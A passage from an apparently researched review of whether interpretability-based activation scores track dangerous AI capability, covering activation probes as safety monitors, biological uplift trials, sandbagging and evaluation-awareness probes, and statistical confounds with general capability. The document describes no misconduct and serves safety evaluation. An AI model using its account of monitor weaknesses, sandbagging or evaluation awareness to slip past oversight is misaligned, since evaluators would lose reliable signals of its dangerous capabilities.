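where *r* is the average activity of the catalogued features on one vector. This gives each action equal weight, however much text the agent reads in between. Averaging the activations before applying the SAE has a cost, however, because a feature that is active on only one or two of the 32 tokens may drop out altogether.

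Tatsat and Shater trained probes on SAE features from two open models to judge whether a step needed a tool. The probes were correct 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B, on data where about half the steps needed one. In one conversation about company finances, the estimated probability that a tool was needed was between 0.55 and 0.88 on the listed steps that required fresh data. It fell to 0.20 on a follow-up that was still about finance but didn't require fresh data, so the signal contained more than the topic.

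A catalogue organised by subject would probably not include the features behind that signal, because the strongest ones had labels such as "numerical values, sequences" and "legal and formal language". As in the classification studies described earlier, probes on raw activations were more accurate on held-out data from the same source.

The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that an internal signal will track success. In a replay of 760 episodes, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that required one. The probe flagged about three quarters of those failures, so the activations often contained evidence that a tool was needed even when the model did not call one. A score based on that evidence could be high throughout a failed attempt.

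### Unsafe actions without harmful text

An agent can also act unsafely when nothing in the conversation looks harmful. For example, a user might ask it to check an invoice, and it might pay the invoice without permission. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) calls this unsafe tool use and distinguishes it from harmful content, such as instructions for arming a drone.

To isolate unsafe tool use, they used 180 pairs of trajectories that had identical messages and final actions and differed only in the description of the tool the agent called. In one pair, the agent was about to send the user's password. The safe description labelled the username and password fields, while the unsafe one left them unexplained.

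They then looked for a difference in the activations. At each layer, they took the activations at the last token, subtracted the safe member of each pair from the unsafe one, and averaged the results to get a direction:

$$v \;\propto\; \sum_i \left(h_i^{\text{unsafe}} - h_i^{\text{safe}}\right).$$

A trajectory's score is its activation vector multiplied by *v*. In general-purpose models, the unsafe member of a pair left out of the calculation scored higher than the safe one in up to 98% of cases, against 50% for guessing. The same method reached 94% inside guard models (separate models trained to label content as safe or unsafe), even though the guard models' own outputs did no better than chance.

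When Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, the edited version scored higher only 54% of the time, so the direction was not simply detecting a badly written tool description.

The researchers calculated a second direction from 258 pairs that differed in harmful content. It was nearly at right angles to the first in most layers. Two random directions in a space this large would also be nearly at right angles, so the researchers split each set of pairs in half and compared the directions from the two halves. The similarity reached 0.81 in a Qwen model and 0.87 in a Llama model, which makes it unlikely that noise explains the near-right angle.

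Another check, within a single benchmark, is less convincing. Jiao and Anderson removed the direction that separated all unsafe trajectories from safe ones. Readouts for each kind of risk then did worse than chance on the other kind. But if that shared direction is an average difference, removing it forces the two remaining differences to point in opposite directions, which would partly explain the below-chance results.

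For domain scores, the matched pairs matter more than the angle. The two texts in each pair are almost identical, so features for hacking or weapons should be about equally active in both, and a score built from those features would miss the difference. Detecting unsafe tool use probably needs a separate probe, or at least a separate catalogue of features chosen by comparing safe and unsafe actions on the same subject. This is an inference from Jiao and Anderson's results, because they did not test SAE features for cybersecurity.

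A probe of this kind is promising as a monitor, although it works much better on the kinds of data it was trained on. Jiao and Anderson trained a linear probe on Qwen3-4B's activations from six sets of agent trajectories. It averaged 80.7 out of 100 on macro-F1, compared with 62.3 for the best guard model. When they tested on each set after leaving it out of training, the probe averaged 62.6 and the guard 61.1. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe fell to 58.3, below the guard, though more elaborate versions still beat it.

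Like the misuse probes described earlier, this probe supports the flagging claim but not the ranking claim. It reads a model's activations while the model processes a finished trajectory, which a different agent may have produced. One of the six sets came from five other agents, including GPT-4o, and the probe used none of their activations. A clumsy agent that leaks a password by accident could therefore score higher than a skilled one that stays within its instructions.

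## Should the score follow how much a model helps people?

Agentic cyber tasks measure what a model can do alone. With biological and chemical weapons, the usual fear is that a person will use a model to do something they couldn't otherwise do. An uplift study is the closest available measure of that harm. For a model *m*, the uplift is

$$U_m = \bar Y_{\text{with } m} - \bar Y_{\text{internet only}},$$

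where *Y* is a participant's result and the bar marks a group average. Some trials divide the two averages instead of subtracting them. Anthropic argues that tests of biological risk should involve real people in something like the feared scenario, and should compare the model with the easiest alternative, which is the internet.

Both features make uplift hard to predict from a domain activation score. Uplift depends on the user as well as the model, and the score includes no information about the user. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that such trials measure a model's maximum capability combined with participants' ability to use it. The comparison with the internet also excludes any help that people could have found online, whereas the score counts all of the model's biology activity.

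### Similar models, very different uplift

Active Site, a research group, ran the largest public trial in a physical laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from a genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials.

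The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The largest difference on a single task was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

With so few successes, the main result is weak evidence about moderate uplift. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Models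 probably helped a little, and a very large effect is unlikely.

Participants' use of the models ranged from almost no tokens to 1.4 million over the trial. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A domain score could not predict any of this, because it is computed without any data about the participants.

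Results on computer-based tasks were much stronger. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, collaborated on the study with SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four test sets with an expert baseline.

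The two studies offered many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also compares the studies and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. A single fixed-prompt score can't match both results, just as it can't match the results of different setups for an agentic task. Anyone who validates the score against uplift has to specify the task and the users.

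Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often beat novices working with models, so people apparently weren't getting the models' best answers on these tasks. The internet-only result is the same for every model, so if all models were equally easy to use, ranking them by uplift on one of these tests would give the same order as ranking them by accuracy. A domain score that agreed with hazardous-knowledge benchmarks would then probably agree with this kind of uplift too, which makes the laboratory result a more independent test.

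### What part of uplift could a score capture?

One explanation for the weak laboratory result is that practical skill comes from experience, which text can't supply. If so, no measure of the model would predict laboratory success very well. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the trial's transcripts and found that the models also gave bad advice.

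Rodriguez and colleagues concentrated on the DNA assembly task. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method. This is purely a computing problem, so a model should be able to help. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as requesting the right ones, but many of those people had asked for several pieces, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore used laboratory notebooks to find which pieces each person used in their last attempt.

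| Stage, in the group with models | People who reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the trial | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded in the laboratory | 12 | 41% |

Under the original count, 12 of the 56 people who chose correctly succeeded (21%), which made hands-on work look like the main barrier. The new figure is 41%. If all 60 people had used the right pieces and method and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory.

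Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that model mistakes may explain part of the low uplift. How large a part is unclear, because the counts in the table cover only the group with models, and uplift also depends on how many people in the internet group made the same errors. Hong and colleagues had found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but they used the original, more generous count.

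At the two advice stages, where 31 of the 60 people went wrong, a domain score is most likely to track how much the model helps. The score has little to do with whether a participant starts the task or handles cells carefully. Even at the advice stages, the model had to compare DNA sequences, which takes more than recalling a fact about biology. Biology features could be just as active when it recommended the wrong piece of DNA as when it recommended the right one.

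A developer could check this by running the transcripts through the model that produced them and comparing the domain score on correct and incorrect advice. If the score were about the same for both, it would be unlikely to predict which models help people more. This test would use many conversations with one model, so it would not need a separate trial for every model. But only the developers could run it, because the models are closed.

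The same transcripts suggest that real novices' questions would be a fairer basis for the score. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope much better with poor prompts. A newer model might therefore help novices more just because it understands vague questions. A score computed on textbook passages or carefully written questions would miss this improvement, although biology features might not reflect it even on novices' questions.

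### What the internet already provides

Even perfect advice adds no uplift if people can easily find it online. Suppose a task requires 100 facts and people can find 70 of them with a search engine. Model A knows 75 of the 100, but 65 of those are already online, so it adds 10. Model B knows only 50, but 25 of those can't be found by searching, so it adds 25. A perfect measure of stored knowledge would rank A above B, but an uplift study would rank them in the reverse order. Models that know more common facts usually know more rare ones too, so such a reversal may be unusual. A designer could reduce the problem by scoring prompts about material that is hard to find online.

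A much larger study shows how weakly good advice and uplift can be related. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested one unnamed model before its release. Its 527 "red teams" were participants who each planned a simulated attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They were non-experts, though all except those in the nuclear group had taken at least one relevant college course.

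In each domain, one group planned with the internet on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. Another group planned only with the internet, and a third used the model from the start. This design separated the model's help in creating a plan from its help in improving one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the same measure improved in both comparisons, by a statistically significant amount and at least 10% of its scale.

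| Domain | Model-assisted work rated expert-level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |

The chemical and radiological results had almost the same share of expert-level work, but only the radiological domain showed material uplift. The internet may have been more useful for the chemical plans. The cut-off may also exaggerate the difference, since some chemical measures came close to it. Either way, a score based on the quality of the model's instructions would not have distinguished the two domains.

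Safeguards can also change uplift. After the first test, the developers trained the model on examples of the misuse they had found and updated its filters, and the model no longer crossed the thresholds in a repeat test. A domain score that tracked stored knowledge might have barely changed, so here too the score and the behavioural result should come from the same version of the model, preferably one without safeguards. Anthropic used such versions in its main trials, and Active Site's participants used models with the safety classifiers turned off.

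### Few trials give a figure for a single model

Testing the ranking claim requires a separate uplift estimate for each model, and the two best-known novice trials don't provide one. Hong and colleagues let participants switch among three companies' models, and added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when these came out during the trial. Zhang and colleagues offered several models because a real attacker could check one model's answers against another's. Offering several models makes the estimate of danger more realistic, but it produces only one uplift figure for all of them together.

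Researchers can't easily use usage records to tell how much each model helped, because participants chose which ones to use. For example, someone who was stuck might have tried a second model, which would make that model look less helpful than it was. Some models also had few users. Only 11% of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study used Claude Opus 4, which became available halfway through.

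A few trials do compare named models:

| Task and users | Model | Result with the model | Internet-only group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons acquisition plan, novices | Claude Opus 4 | 63%, or 2.53 times the control | Yes, 25% |
| Same | Claude Sonnet 4 | 42%, or 1.70 times | Yes, 25% |
| Same, earlier round | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.53 times | Yes |
| Protocol for recovering a virus, PhD-level biologists | Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 critical failures | Yes |
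| Same | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 critical failures | Yes |
| Same, earlier trial | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 critical failures | Yes |
| Plan for reconstructing a pandemic virus, novices | Kimi K3 | 6.6 points | No |
| Same | Beam | 0.4 points | No |

In the first of these trials, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan, which the consulting firm Deloitte graded. The average score was 63% ± 13% with Opus 4 and 42% ± 11% with Sonnet 4. If the margins describe the spread among participants, each average has a standard error of about 4 points, and the 21-point gap is convincing evidence that Opus 4 helped more. If they are already standard errors, the gap could easily be chance. Anthropic also tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one.

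The ratios depend heavily on the control group's score. If that score had been 35% instead of 25%, the uplift for Opus 4 would have been 1.8 times instead of about 2.5, with no change in the model. Two models that share a control group would still rank in the same order, but ratios from different trials are hard to compare.

Anthropic's later trial used more experienced people and a stricter task. Biologists had 16 hours of working time to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Participants with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the internet-only group, although none produced a complete protocol. But protocols written with Opus 4.5 had fewer critical failures than those written with the newer Opus 4.6. That might reflect a real difference between the models, but with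 ten people in each group it could also be chance. The Opus 4.5 group also had four days to use its 16 hours, while the others had three.

Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview as an agent on the same task, without a biologist. Its five protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for biologists using the model. As in Zhang and colleagues' study, people using the model did not clearly do better than the model alone.

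Beam and Kimi K3 both have open weights, so outside researchers could compute their domain scores after training suitable SAEs. Reflection AI gave ten people with no background in science or engineering access to each model for five hours. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would fall from 6.6 to about 1.1. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about which model is more helpful. It also had no internet-only group, so it can't measure uplift for either model.

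The table therefore contains six usable pairs of model and uplift estimate, three from the planning trials and three from the protocol trials. Other developers' documents may contain more, and Gupta and colleagues' survey of earlier work adds two rough ones from 2024. It lists a trial of GPT-4 with 100 participants and one of Claude 3 with 30, and neither found significant uplift. But such trials have been scarce. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with running one.

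Six pairs are too few to validate a score. The two kinds of trial also used different tasks, users and scales, so a researcher would have to rank the models separately within each kind. Each ranking would have only three models, and a score unrelated to uplift would put them in the right order one time in six. All six models are closed and belong to Anthropic, so only Anthropic could compute the scores.

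Running more trials is difficult. For the Active Site trial, finding capable staff was a bigger obstacle than money. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million it gives for LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions. A team of four spent more than a year on the trial, and four new leading models came out while participants were in the laboratory.

Each model in a trial needs its own group of participants to get a separate estimate, although METR notes that giving existing participants another model to use is straightforward. Hong and colleagues had planned on about 75 people per group, so a trial with ten models and one internet-only group would need about 825. That assumes an effect as large as they had expected. Comparing two leading models with each other would usually take more people, because the difference between them is usually smaller than the difference between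 either model and the internet alone.

### Are novices the right people to test?

Some critics would object that novice uplift is the wrong thing to measure, even in larger trials. A novice faces many obstacles to causing a catastrophe, so the first people a model makes dangerous may well be those who already have most of the necessary skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* raises the related possibility that experts in neighbouring fields could use models to fill gaps in their knowledge.

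There is some evidence that experienced users benefit more from a model. In chemistry tests of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model provided more capability to people with more expertise. In tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. Hong and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their own result, that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

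By contrast, several experts who tested Mythos Preview concluded that it helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that people might get this impression because they overlook mistakes outside their own field.

Gupta and colleagues defend testing people who have a little training. They argue that the main question in safety policies is whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat, and that experts could plan an attack without it. They also worry that including experts would inflate the result by mixing their existing skill with the model's contribution.

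The policy argument is reasonable, because there are far more novices than experts, and a small increase in what each novice can do might matter a lot. The worry about inflation is less convincing, because a control group of equally skilled experts without the model would account for their existing skill, just as the internet-only group does for novices. Current policies also cover experts. Anthropic, for instance, has a separate threshold for models that could significantly help expert-backed teams create new weapons.

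Another reason to include experts when checking a domain score is that the score can at best measure what the model contributes, and a skilled user probably brings out more of it. In novice trials, poor questions and unnoticed errors add variation, which weakens any correlation with the score. But experts would start from a higher level, so the task would have to be hard enough to leave them room to improve.

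However, such trials are harder to organise. METR says expert teams are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, encourages Anthropic to scale up its evaluations with human participants.

In a recent exercise with Mythos 5, Anthropic paired six PhD-level biologists with people skilled at using language models and asked them to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a relevant specialist beat all three teams that had one. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Every team had the model, so neither exercise measured uplift. Graders of the first exercise estimated that the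 work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, instead of 16 hours, but there was no control group to check that estimate against.

Asking experts to rate each model would be cheaper, but the ratings so far are too coarse to rank similar models. On Anthropic's scale from 0 to 4, Mythos Preview received a median rating of 2, and biology experts later gave Mythos 5.1 the same median. Individual ratings also vary widely. Two chemistry experts considered Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0.

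## Could general capability explain any correlation?

A domain activation score could agree with all three behavioural measures across a panel of models for reasons that have little to do with biology or hacking. Stronger models do better on almost every test, and researchers call the shared factor general capability. Any two measures that rise with it will correlate across models, whatever their subject. A score built from botany features might therefore predict hacking success about as well as a cyber score does.

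### One factor behind most benchmarks

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely various safety benchmarks follow general capability. They converted 26 chat models' results on 12 general benchmarks to a common scale, then used the weighted combination that varied most between models as the capability score. This score captured 70.8% of the variation in the results. They then compared the models' ranking by capability score with their ranking on WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark. They also had estimates of training compute for 21 of the models.

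| WMDP subject | Correlation with capability score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | −0.875 | −0.911 |
| Chemistry | −0.811 | −0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | −0.860 | −0.857 |

The correlations are negative because Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer, so a model that answered more WMDP questions correctly got a lower score. Using ordinary accuracy instead would make all six correlations positive. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams. Training compute ranked the models on WMDP about as well as the capability score did, and a developer can calculate it without running the model.

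Their models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of early 2024, and a wide range makes correlations stronger. But general capability also dominates newer results. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined the results of 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks to one factor. Both studies took their data from the same leaderboard, so they are not fully independent.

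Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) tested the same idea in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* by predicting benchmark results. They collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with over three quarters of the combinations missing. They hid half of each model's known results and predicted them from the other half and from other models' results. Their method starts from the average for each model and each benchmark, then adjusts for two underlying factors. The typical error was 4.6 points. They could predict the rest of a model's results to within 3.9 points from its results on five well-chosen benchmarks.

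The first factor was general capability, and 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with it. The second ran from coding and long-document tasks to competition maths and agentic search, and CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, was near the maths end. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a different second pattern, common in Claude models, of strong coding with weak vision and maths. An interpretability-based cyber score could therefore be useful by capturing a strength that general capability misses, but it would have to predict cyber results better than five ordinary benchmarks do.

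A model's release date can also create a correlation. In Zhu's data, it accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. SAE designs and dictionary sizes have changed over the same years, so a domain score might rise from older to newer models partly because the newer ones have different SAEs.

### What remains after removing capability

A partial correlation estimates how strongly two measures are related once a third has been taken into account. Let *S* be the domain score, *Y* the behavioural result and *G* general capability. Then

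$$r_{SY\cdot G} = \frac{r_{SY} - r_{SG}\,r_{YG}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{SG}^2)(1 - r_{YG}^2)}}.$$

The product in the numerator is the correlation that *S* and *Y* would have if capability were their only link. To take an invented case, suppose the score and the behavioural result correlate at 0.80, which looks impressive, but the score correlates with capability at 0.90 and the result does so at 0.85. Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, so only 0.035 is left to explain:

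$$\frac{0.80 - 0.765}{\sqrt{0.19 \times 0.2775}} \approx 0.15.$$

Squaring 0.15 gives about 0.02, so the domain score explains only about 2% of the differences in behaviour that capability leaves unexplained. The partial correlation is also very sensitive to the observed correlation. It would be 0.37 if the observed correlation were 0.85, and slightly negative if the observed correlation were 0.75.

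Even if its partial correlation is small, a domain score might have a little incremental validity, meaning that it predicts something simpler measures do not. Zhu found a similarly small gain with benchmarks of paid professional work. The four benchmarks did not form a factor of their own, and a single average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in a held-out professional benchmark. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81% with linear prediction methods. With methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data worse, the average predicted better than the three factors.

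Some correlations remain strong after adjusting for general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared results on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, with results on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The correlation across 19 models was 0.72 after adjusting for two general knowledge tests. Both safety tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, and general knowledge was almost unrelated to the jailbreak results, so the adjustment had little to remove. The dangerous abilities that a domain score should predict do rise with general capability, so the same adjustment could remove more of that score's correlation with behavioural tests.

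The adjustment can also remove too much. General tests often include biology questions, and the planning skill that helps an agent finish ordinary work also helps it finish an attack. A low partial correlation therefore means that the score adds little information beyond general tests, even if both predict dangerous capability well.

### How many models are enough?

Even a strong correlation is very uncertain when it is estimated from only a few models. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the two correlations in the example, assuming the models are independent and the measures roughly follow a bell curve.

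| Models | Interval for a correlation of 0.80 | Interval for a partial correlation of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.22 to 0.96 | −0.68 to 0.81 |
| 15 | 0.49 to 0.93 | −0.41 to 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 | −0.23 to 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 | −0.05 to 0.34 |

A study of eight models could show that the score and the behaviour are related, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether general capability fully explains the relation. A study needs about 30 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.50, controlling for general capability. It needs about 340 if the true value is 0.15, which is far more models than any panel with both SAEs and behavioural results includes.

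Wang and colleagues found that small panels of models can give misleading correlations. Across seven models, AgentHarm safety correlated at −0.64 with the ability to recognise harmless agent behaviour, which looked like a trade-off between caution and good judgement. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

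Counting models also overstates the evidence, because models from one family share training data, design and often a starting checkpoint. Biologists have the same problem with related species. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015) explains that a set of related species contains less information than the same number of independent ones, and in extreme cases no more than a single species. For equal-sized families, a rough formula is

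$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho},$$

where *n* is the number of models, *m* is the number in each family, and *ρ* is the share of the variation that lies between families. Thirty models in six families of five, with half of the variation between families, are worth only about ten independent models. The exact number depends on what the researcher is estimating, but the problem is serious here because the main public SAE collections cover models from just three developers.

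In Wang and colleagues' panel of 18, the correlation was 0.02, but dropping a single developer gave values from −0.22 to 0.39, depending on which one was dropped.

Research on another internal score shows that a trend across model families can disappear within them. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used linear probes to measure how well activations distinguish test prompts from ordinary use. The score grew with model size across 15 models from four families, which ranged from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters.

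Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, applied much the same method to 11 models, with more sizes per family. In Gemma 2, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it peaked at 3 billion, dropped at 7 billion and partly recovered at 14 billion. The original trend may still hold for the models it covered, since the two studies used mostly different ones. But Manek's results show that a developer can't assume an internal score that rises across families will also rise from one model to a larger one in the same family.

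Manek also asked each of the 11 models directly whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. The accuracy of their answers was almost uncorrelated with probe AUROC (about −0.09, calculated from the published figures).

### Noise can hide a link or create one

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences instead of measurement error. Noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them, according to a classic formula from the psychologist Charles Spearman:

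$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\text{rel}_S \times \text{rel}_Y}.$$

If the true correlation is 0.80, the domain score has a reliability of 0.9, and a small uplift study has a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation will be about 0.80 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.48. A researcher might then reject a good domain score because the uplift study was unreliable.

Agentic tests have this problem too. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran 87 tasks with an agent based on Anthropic's Sonnet. Nearly a quarter of the variation in its task scores came from differences between runs of the same task. Of the 24 tasks it passed at least once, it passed only 12 every time. These figures describe differences between tasks for one agent. A model's overall success rate would be more reliable because it averages over many tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes that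 testers report intraclass correlation, a measure of how well repeated runs agree.

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities recovers the true correlation in theory, but this rarely works well in small studies. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* reports a simulation of psychological tasks in which a true correlation of 0.80 produced corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1.

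Errors that affect both measures can inflate the correlation between them. For example, running some models with the wrong chat format might lower both their domain scores and their benchmark results. Formatting can have a large effect on internal scores. In the 2025 work on evaluation awareness, GPT-OSS 20B had a much higher probe score with the developer's default format than with two alternatives.

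Noise in the measure of general capability causes a different problem, because controlling for a noisy measure removes only part of capability's influence. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. In a simulation of 120 days, adjusting for the recorded temperature removed the correlation, but adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, left a partial correlation of 0.33. This false link was statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 simulations.

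The same thing could make a domain score look more useful than it is. Suppose the score and the behavioural result are related only through capability, with the same correlations of 0.90 and 0.85 as before. They will correlate at 0.765, and the true partial correlation is zero. If the researcher's measure of capability has a reliability of α, a formula in *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect* gives the partial correlation that the researcher will find:

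$$\frac{0.765 - \alpha(0.90)(0.85)}{\sqrt{(1 - \alpha\, 0.90^2)(1 - \alpha\, 0.85^2)}}.$$

With a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually consider acceptable, the result is about 0.40. A larger panel of models makes the mistake more likely because it increases the power to detect the false link. With about 50 independent models, the false link would be statistically significant about four times in five.

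Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) show in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* that, all else equal, the false partial correlation grows as the control becomes less reliable. A researcher who adjusts for one general benchmark is therefore more likely than one who combines many to mistake the effect of general capability for a link between the domain score and the behavioural test.

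### Too many versions of the score

A researcher choosing among five layers, four rules for selecting features, three ways to aggregate their activity and two kinds of normalisation can compute a domain score in 120 ways. If none of these versions had any relation to the behavioural result, on average about one would still correlate with it above 0.80 across eight models by chance. Similar versions tend to give similar correlations, so one study might find several above 0.80 and another none. A paper that reported only the best version could therefore look convincing even if the scores were unrelated to behaviour.

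*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this error circular analysis, or "double dipping", because researchers use the same data to choose a measure and then to test it. Brain researchers have argued about it for years. The review *Personality influences the neural responses to viewing facial expressions of emotion* describes how Vul and colleagues criticised "puzzlingly high" correlations between brain activity and personality. In many studies, researchers had selected the small regions of a scan that passed a statistical threshold, then measured the correlation in those same regions. Validating a domain score on the same benchmark that supplied its features would repeat the mistake.

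The choice of layer can change how models rank. In Manek's study, the best layer was near the end of the network in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but within the first few layers in the 14 and 32 billion parameter models. Using a late layer for every model would therefore favour the small ones, and using an early layer would favour the large ones. Both Manek and the 2025 study chose the best layer separately for each model. This could favour larger models, which usually have more layers and so more chances of a high value, although the bias was probably small with 400 test prompts.

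Two other choices affected the trend in the 2025 study. The study scored probes by their distance from chance, so a probe that ranked the prompts backwards could count as strong. It also left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because of unusual patterns and possible exposure to test data, and its appendix shows that they did not follow the trend. Manek later checked Qwen for simple memorisation of that test set and found no sign of it.

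Choices about the behavioural measure matter just as much. Wang and colleagues compared a test of how well models judge agents' behaviour with how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Across the same 18 models, after adjustment for general knowledge, the correlation was 0.41 when the test score measured how well models recognised safe behaviour, and −0.46 when it measured how well they recognised unsafe behaviour. A researcher could therefore report a positive or a negative relation from the same data, depending on which score they chose.

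### Could a score that tracks only capability still be useful?

A defender of domain scores could reply that the reason for a correlation doesn't matter. If more capable models are more dangerous, any measure that tracks capability gives some warning, and a developer could use it to decide which models need an expensive uplift study.

Using a domain score to measure general capability is reasonable if the score is easier to obtain or harder to manipulate than other measures. It probably isn't easier to obtain, since training compute is very easy to calculate and five public benchmarks can be run without an SAE. It is more likely to be harder to manipulate, since feature activity may stay high when a model sandbags. But a model can't lower its own training compute by answering badly either. Training compute also predicted WMDP results well in 2024, and developers know how much they used even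 when outsiders don't. A domain score could be more useful to a tester who has a model's weights and a suitable SAE but no reliable information about how the model was trained.

The reply also holds only if danger keeps rising with capability in the same way. That relationship breaks when a developer changes a model's knowledge of one domain and leaves the rest alone. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, for example, lost much more hazardous knowledge than general knowledge. A score that tracked only general capability would barely reflect that loss. It would also underestimate the danger of a small model trained further on virology papers.

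Ren and colleagues describe the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of treating two measures as different because they have different names. If the biology, chemistry and cyber scores all track general capability, three high scores amount to one finding. A developer who published them as separate results would seem to have much more evidence about a model's dangers than a single general benchmark could provide.

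## Has anyone tested the link directly?

Whether general capability explains the correlation between domain scores and dangerous capability is still a hypothetical question, because nobody appears to have measured that correlation. A direct test would need the domain score *S*, a behavioural result *Y* in the same domain and general capability *G* for each of many models. Researchers would then fit

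$$Y_m = \beta_0 + \beta_1 G_m + \beta_2 S_m + \text{error}$$

and check whether including *S* improves predictions for models that played no part in designing the score.

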